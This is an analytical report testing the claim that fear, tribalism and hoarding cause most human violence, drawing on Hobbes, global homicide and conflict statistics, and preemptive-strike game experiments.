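# Whether Fear and Tribalism Cause Most Human Violence, and Whether Removing Them Would End It

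## The claim and the terms it uses

In this report, the removal claim is the view that people are violent mainly because natural selection left them fearful, loyal to their own group and inclined to hoard, and that an agent without those drives would have no reason to fight. The view bears on an old question in ethics and psychology about whether people hurt each other because of what they feel or because of the situations they are in. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have defended a version of it in arguments about artificial intelligence.

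1. Fear, tribalism and hoarding cause most human violence.
2. These drives are products of natural selection, not of reasoning.
3. An agent without them would lack motives for violence.
4. So removing them would remove the problem.

Tribalism here means dividing people into one's own group and others, and treating them differently for that reason. Hoarding means gathering and guarding more resources than one currently needs.

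Steps 1 and 2 could both be true and step 3 still false. Smoking causes most lung cancer, yet people who have never smoked get lung cancer too. Suppose the three drives lay behind nine killings in ten. The tenth would have some other cause, and neither premise gives any reason to think that an agent without the drives would be free of that cause. Reaching step 3 requires assuming that no other motive leads to violence and that conflict never starts without a violent motive. But it could start that way if two sides both preferred a deal to a fight and neither could trust the other to keep it. Most of the dispute is about whether these strong assumptions are justified.

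Step 4 has a further gap, since a drive that provokes some violence may also prevent other violence. Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a free psychology teaching text, warns that programmes aimed at a single cause of aggression are "bound to fail", because aggression has many causes. That warning concerns programmes for aggressive people, not a change in human nature, but it may still bear on the removal claim, which names only three causes.

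### Violence and aggression

According to Noba, most social psychologists call an act aggressive when one person intends to harm another who wants to avoid the harm. They call it violent when the intended harm is also physical and extreme, such as injury or death. Screaming at someone is aggressive but not violent. A dentist's painful injection is neither, because the dentist intends to help.

Other definitions are broader. *Violence*, an entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), requires force and intent but counts psychological damage and deprivation among the possible injuries. *On Defining Violence, and Why It Matters* sorts rival definitions into four camps and combines them to define violence as behaviour that is intentional, unwanted, nonessential and harmful. All of these definitions include intent. The narrow sense, intended physical harm, is the most useful for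 the removal claim because the claim's defenders expect killing and wounding to disappear.

A person can intend a harm without wanting it for its own sake. A hired killer may bear his victim no ill will and would gladly take the money without the killing, but he still intends the victim's death because that is how he earns the money. A factory owner who knows that his waste is poisoning a village downstream and does not care does harm through indifference. The deaths do not benefit him, and he would be just as content if the villagers moved away. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does harm by accident. Neither the owner nor the driver is violent in the narrow sense. Step 3 could therefore be true as stated, and an agent with no motive for violence could still kill a great many people.

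Researchers also divide aggression by what sets it off and what it is for. Reactive aggression is an aroused, unplanned attack in response to a threat or provocation, as when a man is shoved in a bar and swings back. Proactive aggression is a planned attack meant to gain something, often with little arousal, as when robbers watch a shop for a week before they go in. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham (2017) links the two to different triggers, neural pathways and functions. He holds that humans are more prone to proactive aggression than many other primates, and less prone to reactive aggression. *Honor in the Wild*, a paper on honour and violence, quotes his view that the proactive attacker pursues a reward "rather than an effort to remove the source of fear or threat".

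If Wrangham is right, fear as people ordinarily understand it belongs mostly with reactive aggression, to which humans are less prone than many other primates. This is a difficulty for step 1 but does not refute it, because how prone humans are to reactive aggression compared with other primates cannot settle how many human deaths each kind of aggression causes.

The division between reactive and proactive aggression is not clean. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, a 2024 study that gathered expert judgements, describes it as the best-known way of classifying aggression but adds that researchers dispute its strict form, since the same person can show both kinds. A single attack can also be mixed. A man who is insulted on Monday and lies in wait for the offender on Friday has both reacted to a provocation and made a plan. A general who bombs an airfield because he expects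 an attack from it is harder to classify. He acts coldly and in advance, which looks proactive, but his whole purpose is to remove a threat. Whether he acts out of fear depends on how "fear" is defined.

### Fear as emotion and fear as expectation

Fear as emotion is the evolved bodily and mental state that prepares an animal to freeze, flee or fight. Fear as expectation is an agent's belief that another may harm it, which the agent can hold without feeling any emotion.

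The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made much the same distinction in *De Cive* (1651). He had argued that lasting societies began in people's fear of one another, and critics objected that people so frightened could never have borne the sight of each other. Hobbes answered that they took fear to mean only being "affrighted", whereas he included "a certain foresight of future evill", along with distrust, suspicion and taking precautions. He gave examples of things people can do without feeling frightened: they shut their doors when they go to sleep, travellers carry swords because of thieves, and even the strongest armies sometimes negotiate because each is wary of the other's power.

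"Fear" can mean expecting harm or feeling alarm, and either can occur without the other. A householder who learns that burglars have broken into three houses on her street this month might expect a burglar, fit a better lock and put a heavy torch beside the bed, yet still sleep soundly. Her neighbour's pulse might race during a horror film even though she knows that nothing on the screen can touch her. If a stranger climbs through the householder's window, she may hit him with the torch, and her belief about what he might do is enough to explain the blow.

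This matters for step 3 because even a perfect method of removing the emotion would leave the belief in place. The belief goes away only if the danger does, or if the agent loses the ability to notice danger, and that loss would hardly make it a better reasoner. Whether the emotion makes people attack is a separate question for experiments.

The emotional sense of "fear" is itself ambiguous. In *Coming to terms with fear*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2014) complains that phrases like "fear system" blur the conscious feeling of fear with the nonconscious processes that control an animal's defensive responses to threat. He writes that the two interact but are not the same. Removing "fear" might then mean dulling a feeling or disabling a set of reactions. Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear* includes a functional definition of fear as a brain's construction of defensive actions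 for survival. This definition is so broad that the householder's new lock arguably counts as fear. An agent without fear would then take no precautions, which is probably not what defenders of the removal claim have in mind.

### What it means to call a drive evolved

An evolved drive is one that is at least partly heritable and that spread because ancestors who had it left more descendants than those who did not. The psychologist William von Hippel, in *Evolutionary Psychology and Global Security*, gives the example of raiding between small societies. Successful raiders captured cattle and women and so had more children, which he thinks helped to keep conflict between groups going. McDonald, Navarrete and Van Vugt (2012), in *Evolution and the psychology of intergroup conflict*, describe tribalism as a tendency to treat insiders well and outsiders badly, and suggest that it is an adaptive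 response to the threat of attack by coalitions (people acting together).

This is a hypothesis. If it is correct, attacks by groups were a danger before the tribal inclination developed, or became one alongside it. Tribalism may then contribute to that kind of violence without being its whole origin, which complicates a simple reading of step 1.

An evolved drive need not be fixed. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, fighting is dangerous when the other side fights back, so selection would not favour attacking in every situation; a threatened animal may attack or run. Behaviour also changes as people develop. According to Noba, children between one and three are the most aggressive age group, and about a quarter of their interactions in free play are aggressive, but most of them then learn to restrain themselves. The same text reports that England's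 estimated murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in the fourteenth century to 0.6 by the early 1960s. A fortyfold fall in about six centuries is very hard to attribute to genetic change, and law, custom and circumstance seem to have had a very large effect on how violent people were.

An evolutionary origin neither justifies a drive nor discredits it. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and raiding for captives may have done that, which would explain the raids without excusing the raiders. Parents' love for their children evolved too. Step 2 contrasts natural selection with reasoning as sources of a drive, but behaviour that comes from instinct can still make sense. A squirrel stores food by instinct, and a person who has thought carefully about the coming winter may do the same.

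An evolutionist would also list more than these three drives. Von Hippel gives a prominent place to cooperation that stops at the edge of the group, but he adds two other evolved obstacles to peace. One is a relative sense of fairness, which leads people to reject agreements that would benefit both sides if the other side would gain more. The other is self-deception, which leads people to believe that their cause is uniquely righteous and certain to win. Neither is obviously a form of fear, tribalism or hoarding. Some of his account is speculative, and he says that theories of how the human line split from its chimpanzee-like relatives rest on substantial conjecture. He also thinks that people can overcome all of these obstacles, partly through agreements designed to make cheating impossible, which would change the situation but not the drives.

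### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

Hobbes gave an early and still very clear division of the causes of violence in *Leviathan* (1651). He found three principal causes of quarrel in human nature: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation.

Diffidence, which in Hobbes's English meant distrust, is the one close to fear, mostly in the sense of expecting harm. Where no common power protects people, each can foresee that others may come to take what he has. Hobbes considered it reasonable in that position to strike first, by force or trickery, until no one else is strong enough to be dangerous. Even people who would happily live within modest bounds have reason to do this, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and would in time overwhelm anyone who only defended himself. The argument depends on what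 each person has reason to believe about the others, so it would hold even for people who never panicked.

In competition, two people become enemies because they want the same thing and cannot both have it. Hobbes called this the most frequent reason why people wish to hurt each other, at least where they can neither share the thing nor divide it. Competition overlaps with hoarding but does not require it. For example, two men dying of thirst may compete for one cup of water, though neither is storing up more than he needs.

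Glory covers fights over what Hobbes called trifles, such as a word, a smile or a difference of opinion that someone takes as a sign of contempt for himself or for his family, friends, nation or profession. It therefore includes part of what people now call tribalism, which is wounded pride on behalf of one's own side. It also covers killings over an insult to the killer alone, who need be neither tribal nor afraid.

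On this scheme, removing fear as an emotion would leave competition and glory in place and would not eliminate diffidence either. Hobbes thought it would even make matters worse. "If all fear were removed", he wrote, people would by nature be drawn much more greedily to dominating others than to living in society with them. In *Leviathan* he put the fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace. His ranking of the causes is a conjecture, because he had no figures and argued from how people behave in company, what they lock up at night and what he believed about life without government. But the same emotion can start one fight and prevent another, a logical point that needs no figures, and step 4 relies on the unsupported assumption that fear starts more fights than it prevents.

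### Three kinds of removal

"Removing" the drives can mean taking them away from one person, taking them away from everybody, or building an agent that never had them.

If only one person lost their fear and tribalism, the total amount of violence would not necessarily fall. That person might start fewer fights but suffer more attacks, because their neighbours would still be wary and greedy. Hobbes made a similar point about rights rather than emotions. He wrote that a man who gives up his right to use force while others keep theirs would only "expose himself to prey".

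Removing fear from everybody would leave no frightened neighbour to strike first in a panic. It would also remove the fear of death that keeps some people from starting a fight. People would still want things they cannot share, and they could still work out what others might do to get them.

An agent built without the drives is a separate case, because it never had them to lose and its goals depend on how its makers designed or trained it. It would also have to deal with humans who still have the drives. Evidence about one kind of removal is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a patient who loses the capacity for fear through brain damage keeps most other human wants, along with habits learned among people who feel fear, but a machine might have neither.

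## What "main source" can mean, and what the counts of violent deaths show

The claim that fear, tribalism and hoarding are the main source of violence can mean that most people who kill or wound others do so at least partly because they are frightened, hostile to outsiders or determined to guard what they have. It can also mean that most violent acts would not have happened if people had lacked these drives, or that the drives explain why some countries and centuries are more violent than others.

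A drive can be necessary for a killing without being its motive. Suppose a man buys a pistol because he fears burglars, and two years later shoots his business partner with it in a quarrel over money. He did not fear his partner, but without his fear of burglars he would have had no pistol, and the partner might be alive. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's 2023 *Global Study on Homicide* cites studies from Belize, Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago in which personal protection was one of several reasons for getting an illegal gun.

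A motive can also be present without being necessary. A robber may despise his victim's ethnic group, but if he would have shot anyone carrying that much cash, removing his prejudice would not have prevented the killing.

The removal claim is about what would happen if the drives were gone, so it can be true only if the claim about necessary conditions is true. Evidence that many killers were frightened or full of hatred supports only the claim about motives.

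However, necessary conditions are easy to find. Very few killings would have happened if people had no hands, but nobody calls hands the main source of violence. A defender of the removal claim could answer that people need hands for nearly everything, whereas fear and tribalism could be removed without changing much else in human life. That answer adds an assumption, which is doubtful for fear as expectation.

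### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100 per cent

A child with the disorder phenylketonuria has inherited a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent and cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in meat, milk, eggs and most other protein-rich foods. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up and damages the growing brain. A child who starts a low-phenylalanine diet soon after birth usually grows up with normal intelligence. Children without the disorder can eat meat and drink milk safely.

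Of a hundred children whose brains were damaged in this way, none would have come to harm without the faulty genes, so the genes account for 100 per cent of the cases. Almost none would have come to harm if they had all followed the special diet from birth, so ordinary food accounts for nearly 100 per cent as well. The shares add up to almost 200 per cent because each case needed both causes and therefore counts under both.

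The same could be true of violence. Even if fear, tribalism and hoarding were necessary for nine killings in ten, guns, drink or weak policing might be necessary for nine in ten too. Showing that the drives matter a great deal therefore does not show that circumstances matter little, or vice versa.

Phenylketonuria also shows why an explanation of differences depends on what happens to vary. Where everybody eats ordinary food, genes explain why one child falls ill and another does not. If every child in a village had the faulty genes and only some followed the diet, food would explain all the differences between them, even though the disease works the same way in both places.

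### The totals

UNODC estimates that homicide killed about 440,000 people a year between 2019 and 2021, armed conflict about 94,000 and terrorism about 22,000. These figures should not be added together, because homicide includes terrorist killings under the definition in UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026), a guide to the statistics. It defines intentional homicide as an unlawful death inflicted with the intent to cause death or serious injury. Homicide made up roughly four-fifths of the deaths from homicide and armed conflict combined. War between peoples, the kind of violence easiest to attribute to tribalism, therefore caused the smaller share of these deaths.

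The balance has since shifted. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts deaths from violence by states and organised armed groups. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP*, a summary of the programme's latest figures, such violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025. About 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence, in which an organised group attacks civilians, and about 14,500 in conflicts between non-state groups. The remaining 153,600 or so died in conflicts that involved at least one state, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

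Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports from the same programme's data that one-sided violence killed only 14,200 people in 2024. She attributes the rise to the conflict in Sudan, where paramilitaries reportedly massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (2025), use the programme's figures to put all deaths in organised violence in 2024 at almost 160,000. One-sided violence therefore rose from about 9 per cent of the total to about 31 per cent in a single year. These figures don't show how far group identity drives such massacres, but whatever drove these became a much larger source of organised killing within that year. A claim about what causes "most" violence can therefore be true of one year and false of the next without any change in human nature.

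All of these totals are rough. Rustad gives more than 255,000 deaths for 2025, about ten thousand above the university's figure. The sources differ more on civilians. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) gives 37,163 documented civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2025. That count fell by 23 per cent, while Uppsala's count of one-sided killings rose more than fivefold. The UN figure covers only direct deaths that investigators could document in 20 conflicts, and it leaves out 13,165 people who may or may not have been civilians. The Uppsala total also overlaps with the homicide statistics, because its non-state conflicts include fighting between Mexican drug cartels, and police may record those deaths as murders.

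UNODC's worldwide totals are partly guesswork too. If a country has reported only one homicide rate since 2000, UNODC uses it for every missing year, and if a country has reported none, UNODC generally uses the rate for its region. The totals are probably the right order of magnitude, but small changes from year to year mean little.

### What kinds of homicide people commit

UNODC links nearly 40 per cent of homicides worldwide to crime, mainly organised crime and gangs. *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (Global Issues, 2023), a news report on the UNODC study, attributes 22 per cent of homicides to organised crime alone. That is consistent with UNODC's estimate that organised crime killed about 700,000 people between 2015 and 2021, or about 100,000 a year.

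Partners or relatives killed just under 20 per cent of all homicide victims in 2021. UNODC does not give this total, but it can be calculated from UNODC's figures for each sex. Women and girls were 19 per cent of victims, and a partner or relative killed 56 per cent of them, or 10.6 per cent of all victims. Men and boys were 81 per cent, and a partner or relative killed about 11 per cent of them, or 8.9 per cent of all victims.

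Newer figures barely change the result. The UN Statistics Division gives the shares for 2024, and Arab News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* summarises another UN report that gives those for 2025.

| Year | Female share of all victims | Female victims whom a partner or relative killed | Male victims whom a partner or relative killed | Resulting share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
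| 2021 | 19% | 56% | 11% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 20% | almost 60% | 11% | about 21% |
| 2025 | 19% | 60% | 11% | 20.3% |

The same report puts the number of women and girls killed in 2025 at 78,000. If they were 19 per cent of the victims, there were about 410,000 homicides that year, which is still well above Uppsala's count of deaths in organised violence.

Data on the relationship between victims and killers have large gaps. In the 2021 data, this information was missing for 40 per cent of cases with a female victim, and UNODC suspects that partners or relatives committed some of these killings. The data on male victims have similar gaps. UNODC and UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025) therefore gives a range of 44,400 to 55,500 women and girls killed by partners or relatives in 2024, and cautions that this is only a guide to magnitude.

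Even so, a share of about one-fifth counts against the view that hostility to outsiders is the usual motive for killing, because a family is about as close an in-group as people have. UNODC and UN Women trace gender-related killings of women to norms that place women below men, which is arguably a kind of group bias. But that does not obviously explain the killings of men and boys, who make up nearly half of the victims in this fifth. It also requires a very broad definition of tribalism, since a man who holds such views about women may still regard his wife as one of his own people against everyone else.

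Fear is harder to rule out. UNODC and UN Women list an actual or pending separation among the risk factors for a killing by a partner. A man who kills his wife because she is leaving him may dread being alone, want to punish her, or think of her as something he owns. We cannot tell which motive he had just from knowing that he was her husband.

### Situations and emotions

These records classify violent deaths by situation rather than by emotion. UNODC's *The many faces of homicide* lists motivation among the grounds for its classification, along with premeditation, context, the relationship between killer and victim, and instrumentality (whether the killing served some further aim). But UNODC's definitions mostly concern what a killing was for and who was involved, and they have no heading for fear, anger, greed or loyalty.

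UNODC's homicide categories don't show whether a killer acted out of fear or for some other reason, so researchers have to study motives in other ways. A young man who shoots a rival drug dealer might want the rival's street corner, expect the rival to shoot him first, or be avenging a friend. UNODC's definitions put the death under organised crime in every case, because they require only that the killer or the victim belonged to a gang. A robber who shoots a witness may be terrified of prison, but the killing goes under "other criminal activities", which include killings meant to avoid detection. A man who kills his neighbour over a fence goes under interpersonal homicide whether he was frightened or furious.

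The homicide category closest to tribalism is socio-political homicide, which includes hate crimes and other killings that stem from social prejudice. Fewer than 20 per cent of countries report data on it to UNODC, so nobody can tell from these statistics what share of the world's homicides it makes up.

The definition of intentional homicide also leaves out some of the killings in which fear is most obvious. Our World in Data's *Homicides* (2025) explains that kill
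ing in self-defence is not counted, because it is lawful. If a householder shoots an intruder she believes is about to kill her, and the law accepts her plea, the death is left out. The statistics may therefore understate how often fear leads to killing, but we can't tell from them by how much.

Better record-keeping would not fill all of these gaps, because for a large part of the world's homicides no court has established who the killer was or what the killer felt. UNODC (2023) reports that more than a third of all detected homicides are recorded as type "unknown". Across 82 countries with data for 2021, courts convicted four people for every ten homicide victims, and in the Americas fewer than two. These ratios are not exactly the share of killings that end in a conviction, since one killer may have several victims.

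So the claim about motives remains open. The figures are some evidence against tribalism as the motive for most homicides, but almost none against fear, and they don't measure hoarding.

### Japan and Jamaica

The statistics are much more informative about differences between countries. Japan had 0.23 homicides per 100,000 people in 2021, while Jamaica had 53.3 in 2022, a rate about 230 times as high. If people in both countries inherited the same capacities for fear, tribalism and hoarding, those capacities cannot by themselves explain the gap.

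UNODC links about 70 per cent of Jamaica's homicides in 2022 to gangs or organised crime. Without those killings, Jamaica's rate would still be roughly 16 per 100,000, about 70 times Japan's. The presence of gangs also doesn't fully explain the difference, since Japan has very few homicides despite the prominence of the yakuza.

UNODC suggests that criminal groups manage violence in different ways. Parts of São Paulo where one gang is dominant have had less violent crime, and an analysis of Mexican municipalities links a very high presence of organised crime to fewer homicides. In Ecuador, where rival drug gangs compete, homicides rose by 407 per cent between 2016 and 2022. A dominant gang may be a crude version of Hobbes's common power, but this is only one possible reading. UNODC also names weak rule of law, inequality, youth unemployment and the misuse of firearms as influences on violence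 in the region.

Inherited differences in the drives of the Japanese would explain this gap even less well than genes explain the long fall in England's murder rate, because recent changes in homicide have been much faster. Ecuador's homicides multiplied by five in six years, and Brazil's fell from more than 63,000 in 2017 to fewer than 46,000 in 2021. Poor records are also an unlikely explanation. Countries define and record killings differently, but UNODC considers homicide more likely than other crimes to come to the attention of the police, and only an extraordinary failure of record-keeping could create a gap this large.

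A better objection is that people may inherit the same capacity for fear and still differ in how often something arouses it. Somebody who lives between two warring gangs has more to fear than somebody in a quiet suburb of Osaka, and the additional fear might be what makes a dangerous place murderous. If so, fear would vary with violence after all.

Surveys give this idea a little support. According to the UN Statistics Division, about 66 per cent of people worldwide say they feel safe walking alone near their homes after dark. Only about 44 per cent do in Latin America and the Caribbean, which has the highest homicide rate of any region at 19.3 per 100,000. But in sub-Saharan Africa the figure is 63 per cent, close to the world average, although the estimated homicide rate there is 11.7, more than twice the world's 5.1. Women feel less safe than men in every region, yet men commit most homicides.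 Feeling unsafe in the street also differs from the fear that might make someone attack, and where fear and killing rise together, the killing may be causing the fear.

### Shared drives as necessary conditions

A defender of the removal claim can accept all of this and give up the claim about differences. Perhaps the drives are like the faulty genes in phenylketonuria and circumstances are like the diet. Everyone would have the drives, but they would lead to killing only where gangs, guns or weak courts set them off. Japan would then have few homicides because these conditions are rare there, and Jamaica would have many because they are common. The drives could still be necessary for almost every killing in both countries.

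The reply is correct but limited. If the whole world had had Japan's homicide rate in 2021, there would have been about 18,000 homicides that year instead of the 458,000 that UNODC estimates. By that measure, circumstances account for about 96 per cent of homicides. Nobody knows how to give every country Japan's circumstances, but the calculation involves no change in anyone's inherited drives. Those drives could also account for 96 per cent of homicides, or all of them, because the shares of causes that work together can add up to more than 100 per cent.

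But the reply shows only that the drives may be necessary. The fact that a trait is universal is no evidence that violence depends on it. People in Japan and Jamaica also share a capacity for pride, a liking for money and the ability to plan, and each of these could be necessary for many killings in the same way.

Doctors know that the faulty genes in phenylketonuria are necessary for the harm because most children, who do not have the disorder, eat ordinary food and stay well. Comparing national homicide rates cannot show in the same way whether fear, group loyalty or the urge to store things up is necessary for violence, because no country has a population without these drives. That evidence would have to come from people in whom one of the drives is unusually weak, or from experiments that strengthen or weaken one and record whether participants attack.

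## Fear as a cause of attack

Frightened animals usually keep still, hide or run away, and they attack mainly when none of these will work. Assessing fear as a cause of human violence therefore requires asking both what makes an alarmed animal attack and why natural selection made animals so easy to alarm.

### Why selection favours false alarms

Suppose a monkey feeding on the ground hears the grass rustle 1,000 times. A leopard causes 20 of the rustles and the wind causes the other 980, but the monkey cannot tell them apart. It loses one unit of food each time it climbs a tree, and an average of 200 units each time it stays on the ground when a leopard is there, because it may die. It would lose 4,000 units (20 × 200) if it never climbed but only 1,000 if it climbed every time, even though 98 per cent of those climbs would be needless.

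Given these figures, climbing is the better choice whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 200. Monkeys that bolt at almost any noise should therefore leave more descendants than monkeys that wait for proof. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with false alarms from burnt toast to have a detector that never misses a fire.

A careful planner without feelings who faced the same odds and the same possible harm would also climb the tree, because the calculation does not depend on any emotion. Monkeys cannot do the calculation, but fear makes them behave roughly as if they had.

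An animal usually loses far more by attacking than by running away. Suppose the noise comes from a strange monkey that may be about to attack, with the same 200 units at stake, and that fighting it would mean losing 50 units to wounds. Even if fighting always removed the danger, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of an attack was above 1 in 4, and it would never be the best choice while there was a safe tree to climb. Among people, a needless attack can bring the attacker even more harm, because a stranger who meant no harm may have brothers who want revenge. The false-alarm account therefore explains why people are quick to see threats better than it explains why they would attack.

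### Freezing, flight and defensive attack

A frightened animal's response depends largely on how close the threat is and whether the animal can escape. Many animals freeze while a predator is far off, because predators notice movement and may overlook something that keeps still. If the predator comes nearer, the animal runs, provided it has an escape route. When the predator is very close or has cornered it, the animal may attack. For example, a rat that has fled across a room from a person may leap at the person's hand once it reaches the corner. This kind of attack, meant to stop an expected harm, is called defensive aggression.

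*Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?* (Kashihara and Shimizu, 2024) cites earlier work by Cesario and colleagues which suggests that people, too, avoid a threatening group when they can and may turn to aggression when they cannot. If so, being unable to escape may matter as much as fear. For example, if a gang threatened two equally frightened shopkeepers, the one with a cousin in another city might move there, while the one with nowhere to go might buy a gun.

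Weapons give people a reason to attack before anyone has cornered them, because a gun kills from a distance and someone who waits until the threat is close may have waited too long. Chipman (2017), in *The Value of Hope*, retells an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A homeowner hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather walk away, but whoever shoots first has the advantage. Two armed states can be in a similar position.

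### The preemptive strike game

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, built a laboratory version of this situation. Two strangers sat at separate computers with 1,500 yen each and had 60 seconds in which either could press a button. If neither did, both kept all their money. Whoever pressed first lost 100 yen, while the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer strike back.

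A player might press the button out of spite, giving up 100 yen to finish 900 yen ahead of a stranger. A player who would much prefer that both keep their money might also press it, for fear that the other is about to. To separate these motives, the experimenters gave some participants the only working button, so they had nothing to fear from the other player. Only 1 of these 26 participants pressed it, compared with almost half when both players could attack.

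This is much better evidence about causes than the homicide records. The experimenters changed only the other player's power to attack, and nearly all the aggression disappeared. *What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2016) reports a similar result from a different game between groups, in which removing the threat from the other group led to full peace. In both cases, though, the experimenters removed a danger and left people's capacity for fear intact.

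Simunovic and colleagues also ran the game with minimal groups, which experimenters create on a trivial basis. Players attacked 29 per cent of partners from their own group and 32 per cent from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), the same three researchers, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, repeated the experiment with lower stakes. They sorted 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each student received 1,000 yen, and the first to press paid 100 yen and cost the other 500. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "defense". The attack rate was the same, 19.3 per cent, against partners from the student's own group and partners from the other group.

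The sample was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small bias. The evidence against spite is stronger. Afterwards, 157 of the 176 students said they would be more satisfied if both players held back than if they themselves attacked successfully. Only five preferred a successful attack, and all five had attacked. Of the other 29 attackers, 17 said they would prefer that both players held back and 12 had no preference.

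The researchers suggest that the attack rate fell because students now lost less when attacked. This is plausible, but their earlier experiments produced attack rates of 50 and 30 per cent, apparently with the same payoffs, so comparisons between separate groups of students are shaky.

### Partners with a history

In *War or Peace?* (2017), Jing, Gries and colleagues had 320 students in the United States, China and Japan play against partners whose nationality they knew from a flag on the screen. The American students attacked partners from all three countries at almost the same rate. The Chinese students attacked Japanese partners 20 percentage points more often than Chinese partners, and American partners 12 points more often. The Japanese students attacked Chinese partners 25 points more often than Japanese partners, and American partners 11 points more often.

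The researchers also asked the students what share of each nationality they expected to attack them. In all three countries, students who expected more attacks were more likely to attack foreigners. The Chinese students expected attacks from 34 per cent of other Chinese, 45 per cent of Japanese and 46 per cent of Americans, which fits their behaviour fairly well. The Japanese students expected attacks from 56 per cent of other Japanese and 62 per cent of Chinese. That six-point difference seems too small to explain why they attacked Chinese partners so much more often.

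Some of the remaining difference was probably out-group hostility. The experimenters let everyone who had attacked switch to a blue button, which cost both players the same small amount and so offered safety without ruining the other person. Most attackers in each country switched, which indicates that self-protection was a more common motive than hostility. But 15 per cent of all the Chinese students stayed with the original attack against a Japanese partner, and 24 per cent of all the Japanese students did so against a Chinese one.

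What people have recently heard may also affect whether they attack. In a second experiment, Jing and colleagues showed 127 American adults one of two CNN interviews about economic relations with China. Those who watched the more favourable interview made fewer attacks on Chinese partners than those who watched the more hostile one, but attacks on Japanese partners did not show the same effect. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). The hostile interview also made viewers angrier about China's rise without clearly lowering their trust in Chinese people, so anger may have caused some of the attacks that the researchers' theory attributes to fear.

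*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 399 students played against each other as individuals or in groups of three. Individuals attacked groups about as often as they attacked other individuals, and groups attacked other groups at a similar rate. The researchers had predicted more attacks on groups, because people tend to see groups as more aggressive than individuals. Groups that faced a lone individual attacked about twice as often as the players in any other arrangement.

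The researchers suggest that a group had more to lose, because a successful attack cost a group 1,200 yen in total but an individual only 400. The groups may also have reasoned that a lone opponent would be frightened and therefore likely to strike. If so, they attacked because they thought their opponent was afraid, and they could have done so calmly. The experiment did not measure what the groups expected, so neither explanation has much support yet.

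Kashihara and Shimizu changed the game to give people a harmless way to protect themselves. They told 1,153 Japanese participants that their opponent was either Japanese or an immigrant. Each player started with 500 points and could keep them, spend 100 to take 400 from the opponent, or spend 100 to block any attack. Players did not race to press first, and if both attacked, both ended with nothing.

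| Opponent | Attacked | Defended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 13.6% | 41.5% | 44.9% |
| Immigrant | 13.0% | 47.8% | 39.2% |

Neither difference between the opponents reached the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The result for defence came close, so a small effect remains possible. In both conditions, people who could protect themselves without hurting anyone did so more than three times as often as they attacked.

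Many of them were also overcautious, at least in money terms. Only 13.6 per cent of the participants who faced a Japanese opponent attacked, so doing nothing against one would have cost about 54 points on average (0.136 × 400). Yet more than four in ten paid 100 points for protection. The monkey also reacted to many false alarms, but the harms it faced made that worthwhile.

### When a calm player would attack

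*The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis about these experiments, calls holding back "clearly a better choice" because it brings the highest payoff. That is true if the other player also holds back, but whether it is true in general depends on how likely the other player is to attack. The threshold below is this report's own calculation from the published payoffs, not the experimenters' finding.

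Let *q* be the chance that the other player tries to press, *c* the cost of pressing first and *D* the loss from being attacked. Suppose the player is risk-neutral, caring only about average winnings, and is exactly as fast as the opponent.

- A player who holds back loses *D* whenever the other presses, so the average loss is *qD*.
- A player who presses loses *D* only if the other also presses and is faster, which happens with probability *q*/2. Otherwise the player loses *c*. The average loss is (*q*/2)*D* + (1 − *q*/2)*c*.

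Pressing is therefore better when *q* exceeds 2*c*/(*c* + *D*). With the 2013 payoffs, this threshold is 200/1,100, or about 18 per cent. With the 2017 payoffs, it is 200/600, or about 33 per cent.

| Experiment | Cost of attacking | Loss if attacked | Attack pays above | Players who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, without groups | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | about 50% |
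| Simunovic and colleagues, with minimal groups | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | about 30% |
| Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, one against one | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | about 40% |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the first experiment, a player who correctly guessed that half the others would attack could expect 1,175 yen from attacking and 1,000 from holding back. A calm player interested only in money would have attacked. About half of the players held back, either because they expected less aggression or because they disliked harming a stranger. In the 2017 game, attackers earned less on average than players who held back, about 861 yen against 904, so they either misjudged the others or had some motive other than average winnings.

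Such a reason need not be an emotion. A player who especially wants to avoid a large loss, or who expects to win the race, should attack at a lower threshold. A player certain of being faster should attack if the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent in the 2017 game, or above 10 per cent in the 2013 game. Such confidence might help explain why 30 per cent of the men attacked in 2017 but only about 5 per cent of the women. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi mention overconfidence among men as a possible explanation, but they had not expected the difference, and the 2013 experiments had not shown a reliable difference between the sexes.

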